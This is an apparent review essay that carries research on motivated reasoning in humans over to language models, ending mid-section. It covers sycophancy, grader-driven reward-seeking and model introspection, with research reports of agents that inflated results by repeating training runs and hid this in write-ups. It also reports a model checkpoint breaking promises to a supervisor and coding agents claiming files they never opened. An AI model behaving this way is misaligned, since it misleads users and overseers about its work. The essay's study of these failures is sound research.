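Researchers commonly interpret a shifted starting point as a response bias and a biased drift as biased processing of the evidence, but even the first interpretation is open to question. *The diffusion model visualizer*, a guide to the model's parameters, describes the starting point as a prior expectation about which response is likely to be right, but also cites an experiment in which it shifted because one response earned a reward. Expecting to see a face involves a belief about the image, which a person who is only ready to press the "face" key may not have.

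### Faces, scenes and factories

In 2019 the psychologist Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues applied the model to an experiment that gave people a reason to want to see one thing over another. Thirty people had their brains scanned while they looked at images that blended a face with a scene. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each image, a teammate bet on "more face" or "more scene". The participant won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. This money depended on the image, not on her answer, so she would earn most by ignoring the bet.

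A participant who has just read the word "face" might see a face because the word made her think of faces. To rule out priming, Leong and colleagues replaced the teammate with an opponent in half the trials. In those trials, she lost money if the bet was right, so a bet on "face" gave her a reason to hope for a scene. Priming would still have made her answer "face" more often. Instead, participants leaned away from the opponent's bet and towards the teammate's. Those with a stronger bias also earned less, and a separate group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, showed the same pattern.

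In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) let people decide how much evidence to collect. In their online game, 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each factory made its own product 60% of the time and the other product 40%. Participants gained points for a correct judgment and lost them for a wrong one. They had also "invested" in one kind of factory, so they received a bonus if they were in it and took a loss if they were in the other, whatever they answered.

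Participants needed to see fewer items, and a smaller majority of the matching product, to conclude that they were in the factory they wanted than to conclude that they were in the other one. They mistook 31% of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones but only 25% of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. A second study with 92 people gave the same results.

Both teams compared versions of the drift diffusion model in which the wish affected the starting point, the drift, both or neither. The table gives each version's fit as a score that penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

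| What the wish affects | Face and scene blends | Factory game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12,735 | 28,695 |
| Starting point only | 12,619 | 28,534 |
| Drift only | 12,546 | 28,521 |
| Both | 12,535 | 28,459 |

The version with both biases fitted best in each study, but the case for a starting-point bias is weaker in the face and scene study. Adding it to the drift bias improved the score by only 11 points. The estimated shift was 0.051, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.105, which just includes zero. Leong and colleagues called the evidence strong because 96.8% of the estimated distribution lay above zero, which passed the 95% threshold they had set. The drift bias was clearer, at 0.092 with an interval from 0.015 to 0.168. In the factory game, the intervals for both biases excluded the unbiased value, though the starting point was only slightly off centre, at 0.512 on a scale where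 0.5 is neutral.

The factory game also shows how a bias at one stage can look like a bias at another. Deciding when to stop searching belongs to the attention stage, but biased interpretation can also cause early stopping. Someone who overrates every welcome item will reach her threshold sooner, even if she has no separate tendency to cut a pleasant search short. She may also stop early because she already leaned toward the welcome conclusion before the first television appeared.

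### What a biased drift can mean

Gesiarz and colleagues concluded that people give more weight to desirable evidence. Their best-fitting equation describes something slightly different. In simplified form, both studies used

drift = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × evidence + *b*₂ × wish

The last term adds a fixed push, whatever the evidence. If people gave welcome evidence extra weight, the wish should change the effect of the evidence. Gesiarz and colleagues tried versions in which it did, and these fitted worse than the version with the fixed push.

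A biased drift, meaning a fixed push toward one answer, could arise because every image looks a little more like a face to someone who hopes for one. It could also come from a readiness to answer "face" that grows while she is deciding. Leong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and wrote that a biased drift alone was not enough to establish a bias in perception.

This problem arose in practice in the experiment with the hidden squares. Kloosterman and colleagues told people to be generous or strict in their answers. That looks like a pure change of response strategy, which on the usual reading should have moved the starting point. But a model with a changed drift fitted better for 15 of the 16 participants, although both models looked about equally good to the eye. Kloosterman and colleagues also found related changes in brain activity over the visual cortex, and argued that people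 carry out such a strategy by altering how they accumulate sensory evidence. If they are right, a deliberate way of answering can change how people process the image, and biased perception and biased answers are less distinct than the model's labels suggest.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, compared three sources of bias in the same task. People judged whether lines were longer or shorter than a reference line. The researchers biased these judgements with Müller-Lyer arrowheads, with unequal penalties for the two kinds of error, or by showing one kind of line more often. Arrowheads mainly changed the drift, while penalties and frequencies had more effect on the starting point. But penalties and frequencies also changed the drift, and in one of three experiments the penalties changed it more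 than the illusion did. The researchers could recognise the illusion's profile by comparing it with the others. Someone with estimates from only one kind of bias could not have told whether that bias came from perception.

### Adding a second measure

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues therefore also asked people to show what they had seen. 138 participants looked at a line for half a second. They learned only after it disappeared whether they had to classify it as long or short or reproduce its length. They could not prepare for one task while looking, so whatever affected their view of the line should have affected their answers in both tasks.

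All three manipulations biased the classifications, and the penalties had the largest effect, at 1.08 standard deviations. People who faced a heavier fine for wrongly saying "short" said "long" more often, but they did not draw longer lines. The effect of the penalties on reproductions was −0.12, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about four and a half to one. Only the arrowheads clearly changed the reproductions, by 1.29 standard deviations.

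Leong and colleagues used brain activity as their second measure. They trained a classifier on scans of the same participants looking at unmistakable faces and scenes, then applied it to scans of them looking at the blends. Activity in the visual areas looked more like the pattern for whichever category people hoped to see. The average effect was modest (*p* = .04), but it was larger in people whose answers were more biased. Its size correlated with people's drift bias but not with their starting-point bias. Starting-point bias correlated instead with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward. On trials where people went on to give the answer they wanted, this activity was already higher before the image appeared.

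These results are harder to explain purely by a bias in answering, because a readiness to press one key would not obviously make the visual cortex respond as if to a different picture. But each image stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough for a participant to look mainly at the eyes of the face or mainly at a building. Where she looked would affect which parts of the image reached her visual cortex, so the scan could show a difference even if she interpreted everything she looked at fairly.

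### Following the eyes

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, argued that where people look and how they answer could together account for apparent effects of motivation on perception. They ran four experiments and concluded that motivation changes where people look and what they say, but not how the brain interprets the information it receives.

Their most direct evidence comes from the second experiment. Twenty people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which had moved faster. The eyes match their speed to the speed a person perceives, and in a block without special rewards, eye speed and reports agreed closely. In the next block, half of the participants earned 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second. The rewards were reversed for the others. Reports shifted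 strongly towards the better-paid answer, with an average bias of 1.75 on the researchers' index, compared with 0.04 for eye movements.

The eye movements did not depend on the choice of answer, so they are a good second measure. But they are not very precise with 20 people, and the data don't rule out a bias about half as large as the one in the reports. Wolf and colleagues measured how the eyes followed each dot within half a second of its appearance, so they could have missed an effect of a wish on how people later remembered and compared the two speeds.

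The rewards are a bigger problem for the comparison with Leong's experiment. Wolf and colleagues point out that accurate participants earned the most money. That is true of someone who can always tell which dot is faster, but someone who is unsure has a reason to favor the answer that pays more. If a wrong answer costs nothing, she should choose the 10-cent answer whenever she thinks it has more than a one-in-eleven chance of being right. A participant could therefore shift her reports to earn more, without deceiving herself about the dots or hoping for a particular result.

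Leong and colleagues had raised this point about earlier studies, in which rewards biased the answers but not perception. The penalties for wrong answers in the line experiment had the same effect. The table compares the experiments.

| Task | What the extra money depended on | Second measure | Did it shift with the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and scene blends | The image | Activity in visual areas | Yes |
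| Line lengths | The answer and whether it was right | Reproduction of the line | No |
| Moving dots | The answer and whether it was right | Pursuit eye movements | No |

The second measure shifted only in the experiment where people stood to win or lose money depending on the facts and had nothing to gain from a biased answer. This may be because wanting something to be true affects perception in a way that being paid for an answer does not. But the experiments also differ in their images and measures, and gaze can influence brain activity more easily than it can influence a drawn line, so we can't tell from these three experiments which explanation is right.

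### Does gaze explain the rest?

In their first experiment, Wolf and colleagues asked 60 people to detect faint digits in two noisy discs, one above the other. Correctly reporting that a digit was present earned points equal to its value, and one disc contained mostly high digits. Sensitivity was a little higher for that disc, with a *d′* of 0.63 against 0.45, but the difference just missed significance. People's eyes also landed slightly nearer to that disc on average, and those whose eyes landed nearer detected its digits better. The difference in sensitivity disappeared once the researchers adjusted for where the eyes landed.

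This supports a path from reward to gaze to accuracy, but the difference in accuracy was small and uncertain. The researchers also made the adjustment statistically, using eye movements that participants chose themselves. The experiment mainly concerns sensitivity, but the values of *c* also suggested that people were more inclined to report a digit in the high-value disc. Wolf and colleagues accepted that this could reflect either perception or reporting.

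The third and fourth experiments used ambiguous pictures of the kind used to study wishful seeing, including face and house blends, the duck-rabbit and the seal figure from the orange-juice experiment. In the third, 16 people reported each change in what they saw. With the blends, their gaze began to differ about a third of a second before they reported a change. When the researchers asked them to try to see one version of a picture, where they looked depended on the version.

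The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. People reported each change in what they saw by pressing a button, which takes a few hundred milliseconds, so their eyes may have moved after the change but before they pressed the button.

The fourth experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled where people looked. They made 24 people look at one of two places in each picture, showed the picture for about 0.3 seconds, and removed it early if the eyes strayed. When people looked between the eyes of the face, a blend needed 43% face to seem evenly balanced. When they looked at a prominent part of the house, it needed 49%. Gaze also affected what people saw in the ambiguous drawings overall, though the effect was not significant for the seal figure.

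Where people look can therefore change what they see. But neither of these two experiments varied a reward. Participants moved their eyes freely, followed an instruction to see one version, or looked where the researchers told them to. Gaze can explain Leong's result only if having money at stake on a face draws people's eyes to the face, as an instruction to see a face does. That is plausible, especially since reward drew the eyes towards one disc in the first experiment. Wolf and colleagues have shown, in different tasks, that each step can happen. They have not shown that a wish changes perception by this route, or that the effect of a wish disappears when the eyes stay still.

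Gaze is also unlikely to explain some results from other laboratories. In the threatened-shock experiment, the striped patch vanished before people could normally move their eyes in response to it, so they had little chance to choose which part to look at. But their lower accuracy on dangerous patterns may reflect how they answered rather than what they saw.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as perception. Wolf and colleagues deny that a wish changes how the brain interprets a given input, but they accept that it can change the input. In the three-stage account, that is a bias at the attention stage, and the person still ends up seeing what she hoped to see. Leong and colleagues suggested that shifts in attention might produce the bias they found, because brain regions that direct attention were more active when people gave the welcome answer. They meant a stronger response to the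 features of the hoped-for category. The two teams disagree mainly about whether a wish still biases what people see when they take in the same parts of the same picture.

An experiment combining the two designs could test this. Participants would first see the teammate's or opponent's bet, so that their money depended only on the image. They would then see a brief blend while keeping their eyes on a fixed point. Afterwards they would either name the stronger category or adjust another blend to match the one they had seen, without knowing beforehand which task they would get. If participants' wishes changed their matches even with gaze fixed, neither biased answering nor a choice of where to look would explain the result well. If their wishes changed only the category they named, the bias would probably be in the response. If their wishes changed the matches only when they could look around,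 the bias would come from where they looked.

Controlling where people look would not fully control their attention, because they can attend to one part of an image while looking at another. Wolf and colleagues tested for this in their first experiment by flashing striped patterns at the two disc locations, and found no difference between the two. But they ran this test on separate trials, before any discs had appeared, so attention could still have shifted once people had a digit to look for.

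## What would count as a wish, and as each stage, in a language model?

Psychologists made people wish for a particular conclusion by promising them a snack or threatening them with a shock. It is unclear whether a language model wants anything, and an experimenter can't reward it with food. But she can still use the psychologists' method by changing which conclusion is favoured, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

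That procedure can also serve as the definition. A model has a wish for conclusion A if some pressure towards A makes it conclude A more often than the same pressure towards B would, on the same evidence:

effect of the wish = P(concludes A | evidence, pressure towards A) − P(concludes A | evidence, pressure towards B)

The word then refers only to a pressure that changes answers, and implies nothing about feelings.

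Suppose a model receives the records of both companies and the report on A's layoffs, and the user adds either "I hope A beats B" or "I hope B beats A". If the model predicts A in 70 of 100 runs when the user hopes for A, and in 45 of 100 when the user hopes for B, the effect is 25 percentage points. Both sentences name both companies, so neither is singled out as the team was in the World Cup experiment. If the model predicts A in 90 of 100 runs with either sentence, the effect is zero, and this test gives no evidence of a wish even if the model's predictions about A are badly wrong.

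The user must also ask for the most accurate forecast. If she tells the model to argue for A and it does, it has followed an instruction, and we learn nothing about how it judged the evidence.

### Four sources of pressure

Pressure towards an answer can come from at least four places. One is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training.

| Source | Two versions of the contract case | What else may change |
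|---|---|---|
| User's stated view | The user thinks A will win, or thinks B will | Her opinion may be evidence |
| Assigned persona | The model plays A's sales director, or B's | The role may amount to an instruction to argue for one side |
| Trained objective | Training rewards forecasts of A, or of B | Training may alter what the model knows |
| Belief about a grader | The model has learned that the grader favours forecasts of A, or of B | The model may infer that users want the same, or that the favoured forecast is correct |

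The user's view and the persona are in the context, so an experimenter can change them by editing a sentence. A trained objective and a lasting belief about a grader are in the weights, so changing them requires training separate copies of the model. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained copies of a small model to prefer either safe or risky options. Each copy produced justifications for the options it had been trained to prefer when its instructions called for the opposite.

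Most of these pressures, such as a grader's score, depend on what the model writes and not on the facts. In this respect they resemble the fines in the line-length experiment, which biased people's classifications but not their drawings, more than the bets on faces and scenes. The analogy gives some reason to look for bias at the response stage in models, but it doesn't show that it occurs there.

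### When the user's opinion is evidence

A user who writes "I think A will win" may know something about the industry. A model that ignored her would be wasting information, so some movement towards her view is rational and should not count as the effect of a wish. Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

P(A | opinion) = P(opinion | A) × P(A) / [P(opinion | A) × P(A) + P(opinion | B) × P(B)]

Here P(opinion | A) is how often users like her back A in cases that A wins, and P(opinion | B) is how often they back A in cases that B wins. If the records alone justify even odds and these two rates are 70% and 40%, the model should move to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20), or 64%, for A. The table compares her with two other users, for a model that moves to 80% for all three.

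| Users like her back A when A wins | They back A when B wins | Justified chance of A | Answer of 80% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30 points too high |
| 70% | 40% | 64% | 16 points too high |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10 points too low |

The same answer can be sycophantic with one user and too stubborn with another. If a user says only who they hope will win, that is easier to interpret than an opinion about who will win, because people's hopes are usually weaker evidence about the outcome.

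Researchers seldom know how reliable a user is, so they compare a model's answers across conditions. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six small or older models for probabilities in three conditions. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third party's belief that an outcome would occur, or the same belief with "I" in place of the name. The tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether it was acceptable in a given country. If the user's belief shifts the model's probability more than the third party's does, the extra shift may be sycophancy.

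All six models moved further toward a belief when it was attributed to the user rather than a third party, but the size of the difference varied widely. With direct questions, the extra shift was equivalent to moving from 50% to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 50% to 76% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's belief had an effect equivalent to moving from 50% to 58%, and attributing it to the user added only about two points. Without the third-party control, the whole ten points would have looked like an effect of the belief being the user's. The control assumes that a model should trust a stranger identified by a first name exactly as much as the user, which isn't obviously right.

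Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to check whether each model's answers were consistent with its own probabilities. They asked the model separately for the chance of an outcome before any evidence, and for the chance of seeing the evidence if the outcome did or did not occur, then calculated what it ought to conclude. A model that ought to conclude 67% might state only 60%, and a user's agreement might then push it to 67%. Sycophancy would remove the error without making the model better at weighing evidence. Such improvements did occur when models had moved too little, and errors grew when models had already moved too far. The method nearly guarantees this result, because Atwell and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the answer began below or above the target and looked at those that then moved up. Their target also doesn't treat the user's opinion as evidence, so it counts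 any deference that a well-informed user deserves as error.

A user who makes a claim is both a source of evidence and the audience for the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separated these roles in four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. Models adopted the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than from the user, and the rate rose with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's option. Still, an unsupported claim influenced models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

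Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader checking the facts would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions, and a separate check showed that the models distinguished between the two audiences. This is evidence against the idea that models represent the correct answer but agree with the user only when the user will see the response. It doesn't rule out that models learned to agree by pleasing users and still do so when the user won't see the answer.

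Low sycophancy can also reflect a general resistance to changing position. In a comparison that included helpful corrections, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For sources described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted well-supported opinions almost as much as unsupported ones. A researcher looking for a wish therefore needs to know how a model responds to evidence in general before interpreting how often it agrees with a user.

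### What the grader rewards

The most complete example of varying a model's wish involves the graders used in reinforcement learning. A model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

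In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos, that presented the grader's preference as a known fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what was rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on it, because the model might then simply have imitated the behaviour.

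In early trials, Højmark and colleagues could not change a model's beliefs about the grader without also changing its beliefs about what others want. They used models they had trained to please a particular authority. One of these aimed to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what its grader likes could infer that users want the same thing, and comply to serve the users. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Manipulating a user's opinion raises the same problem, because both manipulations change what the model has reason to believe as well as what is favoured.

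Their solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the developer prefers single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader prefers double, developer single) − *R*(grader prefers single, developer double)

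A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. It can't be doing so to serve the developer, since each copy had learned that the developer wants the opposite.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they assigned the aim as a persona, kept the runs in which the model acted on it, had the model rewrite its reasoning without mentioning the instruction, and trained on the result. The method identified the right authority for all three versions on short programming tasks. On three harder sets of tasks, it failed for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and users conflicted. They attribute this failure to that version's weak training, which is plausible because the original model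 already favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
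|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of a broken promise rose about 68-fold for the late checkpoint and about twofold for the early one. The difference between checkpoints also appeared in a task that involved falsifying reports. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's stylistic preferences influenced the model more as training went on, while its handling of conflicts between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints had therefore not just become more responsive to all authorities.

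The mirror-image design mattered because comparing rates before and after training would have been misleading. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting rate, probably because they all discussed honesty. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the training as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so comparing only those two rates would have suggested that the belief had no effect.

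The evidence comes from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because models did not always recall what they had learned while working on a task.

The experiment is also limited as a test of the three-stage account. A model can choose to use quotation marks or break a promise without misjudging any evidence, so the experiment establishes a pressure of the right kind but not motivated reasoning. To test for motivated reasoning, a researcher could write documents for one copy of the model in which the grader rewards forecasts that favour the older company while users want forecasts that favour the newer one, swap the two companies in the documents for a second copy, and give both copies the contract case.

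### Agents that overstated their results

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and reading files, sometimes report more success than they had. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a case from the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

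Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups explained the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the methods built on.

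By the definition above, this counts only as overstatement, the counterpart of overoptimism in people, and not as motivated reasoning, because nobody varied which result was favoured. The agents may have learned from published papers to present a method confidently and omit failed attempts, in which case they would write the same way even if everyone hoped the method would fail. Owen and Bye think the repeated runs were probably reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in how work is scored, but they leave open how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The transcripts make it less likely that the agents simply didn't understand the statistics, but they can't show what the agents would have done if a negative result had been equally welcome.

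A proper test would give two groups of agents the same completed set of training runs to write up, one for a team that hopes the new method works and the other for a team that hopes to show it doesn't. If each group slanted its account of the results towards its own team's hopes, the wish would be having an effect. If both groups praised the method equally, something other than the wish would explain the praise.

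The runs must be complete because agents have some control over their results. An agent under pressure to succeed may do better experiments, so its higher claims may be sound. But using completed runs also prevents the agent from searching for good scores. A second version would have to let the agents choose experiments, and count how often each group repeated disappointing runs and how often it repeated pleasing ones.

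### The three stages at two scales

The three-stage account can apply either to everything an agent does over hours of work or to the calculation that produces a single answer, and these two versions test different stages.

| Stage | Across an agent's work | Within one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Searching: which files it opens, which experiments it runs, when it stops | Information flow: which parts of the context affect the internal states that lead to the answer |
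| Interpretation | Assessing: what it takes the results to show | Internal evaluation: how far those states favour one answer over another |
| Response | Reporting: what it tells the user | Readout: how those states become the words of the answer |

At the larger scale, researchers can inspect much of the process, because logs record which files an agent opened and which programs it ran. They can then compare the logs with the final report. In the Epoch case, repeating runs until one looked good is part of the search, and omitting the repeats from the write-up is part of the report.

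NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, made that kind of comparison for 12 agents reviewing collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file. These figures show shortcomings in searching and in reporting. They would be evidence of a bias towards a conclusion only if the choice of which files to skip, or which omissions to conceal, changed with the conclusion that was favoured.

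Within one answer there is no such log. The evidence is already in the context, so selection can only mean that some of it affects the answer and some has little or no effect. If the user hopes that A will win, the report on the layoffs might not influence the model's later states at all, or it might influence them less than it should. The states might also favour B while the model still writes "A". A researcher has to intervene on the calculation or measure the states to tell these cases apart.

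### Where the mapping is loose

The scales are nested, which can make a single bias look like two. An agent's decision to open a file is also text that the model produces, with its own information flow, evaluation and readout. A one-sided search might therefore come from a bias in how the model turns its assessments into actions. A chain of thought falls between the scales. Each word is an output that then becomes part of the context, so a slanted sentence near the start can serve as evidence for everything that follows.

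Unlike the forecaster, a model may also sometimes answer without first forming an assessment. It might go from the user's words to an agreeable answer without any intermediate state that represents what the evidence supports. In that case, there would be no fact about whether it misjudged the evidence or misreported its judgement.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) separates a model's private assessment from its answer by treating sycophancy as a rate, λ. At λ = 0 the model always reports its private assessment, and at λ = 1 it always follows the user. This places the bias entirely in the answer. The paper reproduces cases in which the written reasoning argues for one conclusion and the final line gives the opposite. These cases look like failures to report the model's assessment, but they don't show that sycophancy generally works that way.

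A layer's depth in the network doesn't reliably show which stage it belongs to either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research that traced sycophancy to late layers, where models override facts they have learned in favour of the user's view. These layers are closer to the answer, but they may still be involved in weighing evidence. The weights also don't divide neatly into those for reasoning and those for pleasing users. When Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

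A bias at the attention stage means that the wish changes which evidence affects the conclusion, whichever components are responsible. This stage is not the same as the model's attention heads, which move information for every purpose. One head may carry the user's opinion to the position where the answer forms, and another may carry a finished conclusion from the chain of thought into the final line, which is part of readout. Feed-forward networks also affect selection, because they can cancel information that a head has delivered. An agent can also miss evidence by never opening the file that contains it, which leaves its heads with nothing to copy.

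## Can the model's own account show where the error arose?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can give fluent, sincere and wrong answers when asked how they reached a conclusion. Asking is still the easiest way to find out. The forecaster can say which reports she read, what she made of them and whether the $1,000 affected her, and a language model will answer the same questions about itself just as fluently.

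### What people report about their own judgements

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name items such as a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pair raised the average share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

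Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgement by asking what would plausibly have caused it, much as they would explain someone else's. If so, an observer should be able to explain the judgement equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then estimated how each fact had affected their ratings, and observers who had never seen the application guessed how each fact would affect such ratings.

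For ratings of intelligence, participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, participants' estimates correlated between −0.31 and 0.14 with the true effects, and observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

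They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies could not show that people never have access to their own thinking. Critics who reanalysed the job-application data found signs that participants did have some access. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings, argues that the shoppers were wrong about what caused their decision, which is different from being wrong about the process of deciding. That distinction may defend introspection in general, but anyone tracing a biased forecast needs to know the cause.

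People do better in some settings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately.

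That study labelled the attributes on the screen, and participants knew from the start that they should notice how they were choosing. The forecaster might likewise report accurately how much a company's size mattered to her. But the $1,000 may have made her stop reading sooner or doubt the layoffs report more, and neither set of experiments gives reason to think she would reliably notice either effect.

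### Asking a model about itself

A model can give an account of itself by answering a direct question about what it did or would do, or by writing a chain of thought before it answers. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer, but it may still omit something that mattered.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied the observer test to direct questions in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They also asked each model to predict its own rates. The table shows how well different predictions tracked the measured behaviour.

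| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| About itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| About "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

The models evidently knew something about how AI systems behave, but little about themselves in particular. Asking about "you" made one consistent difference. When a model predicted harmful behaviour from a description, its estimate was about 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge.

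Models may find it harder to report a general tendency than the cause of an answer they have just given. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore showed models their own answer to a question that had contained a hint, and asked whether removing the hint would change it. They checked the models' predictions by running them again without the hint. After training on the results of many other such experiments, two models became much better at the task and came close to a stronger model that read the same transcript.

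That improvement did not depend on privileged access, meaning information about a model that only that model can use. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and vice versa.

Some results, however, favour the model's own account. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports an advantage for self-explanation after training, including in identifying which parts of the input affected the output. The conflicting experiments differ in their models, training and questions, so it isn't clear why their results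 disagree. Even if a model correctly said that the user's hope changed its forecast, it might not be able to say whether it had discounted the layoffs report or ignored its own assessment.

### Evidence of limited introspection

The best evidence that models can sometimes report on their internal states comes from experiments that change those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's residual stream while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted the state produced by ordinary text to get a pattern for the concept "all caps". He then added this pattern to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

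Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything on that theme, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified injected concepts about 20% of the time.

A model might name an injected concept correctly by a shortcut, because adding a pattern for "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses this worry and an argument that detecting that an injection occurred is a better test than naming the concept, because a pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of having been injected. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers injected a concept during an earlier turn of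 the conversation and stopped before asking about it. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, but the models' responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred.

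Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's report can depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about a cause. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal states, it accepted the word as intentional, even though Lindsey had written it.

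Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. They also involve detecting strong, artificial signals, whereas a user's hope might alter many small steps in how a model reads a company's records. A model that can detect an injected concept one time in five may be unable to detect that kind of influence.

### What chains of thought leave out

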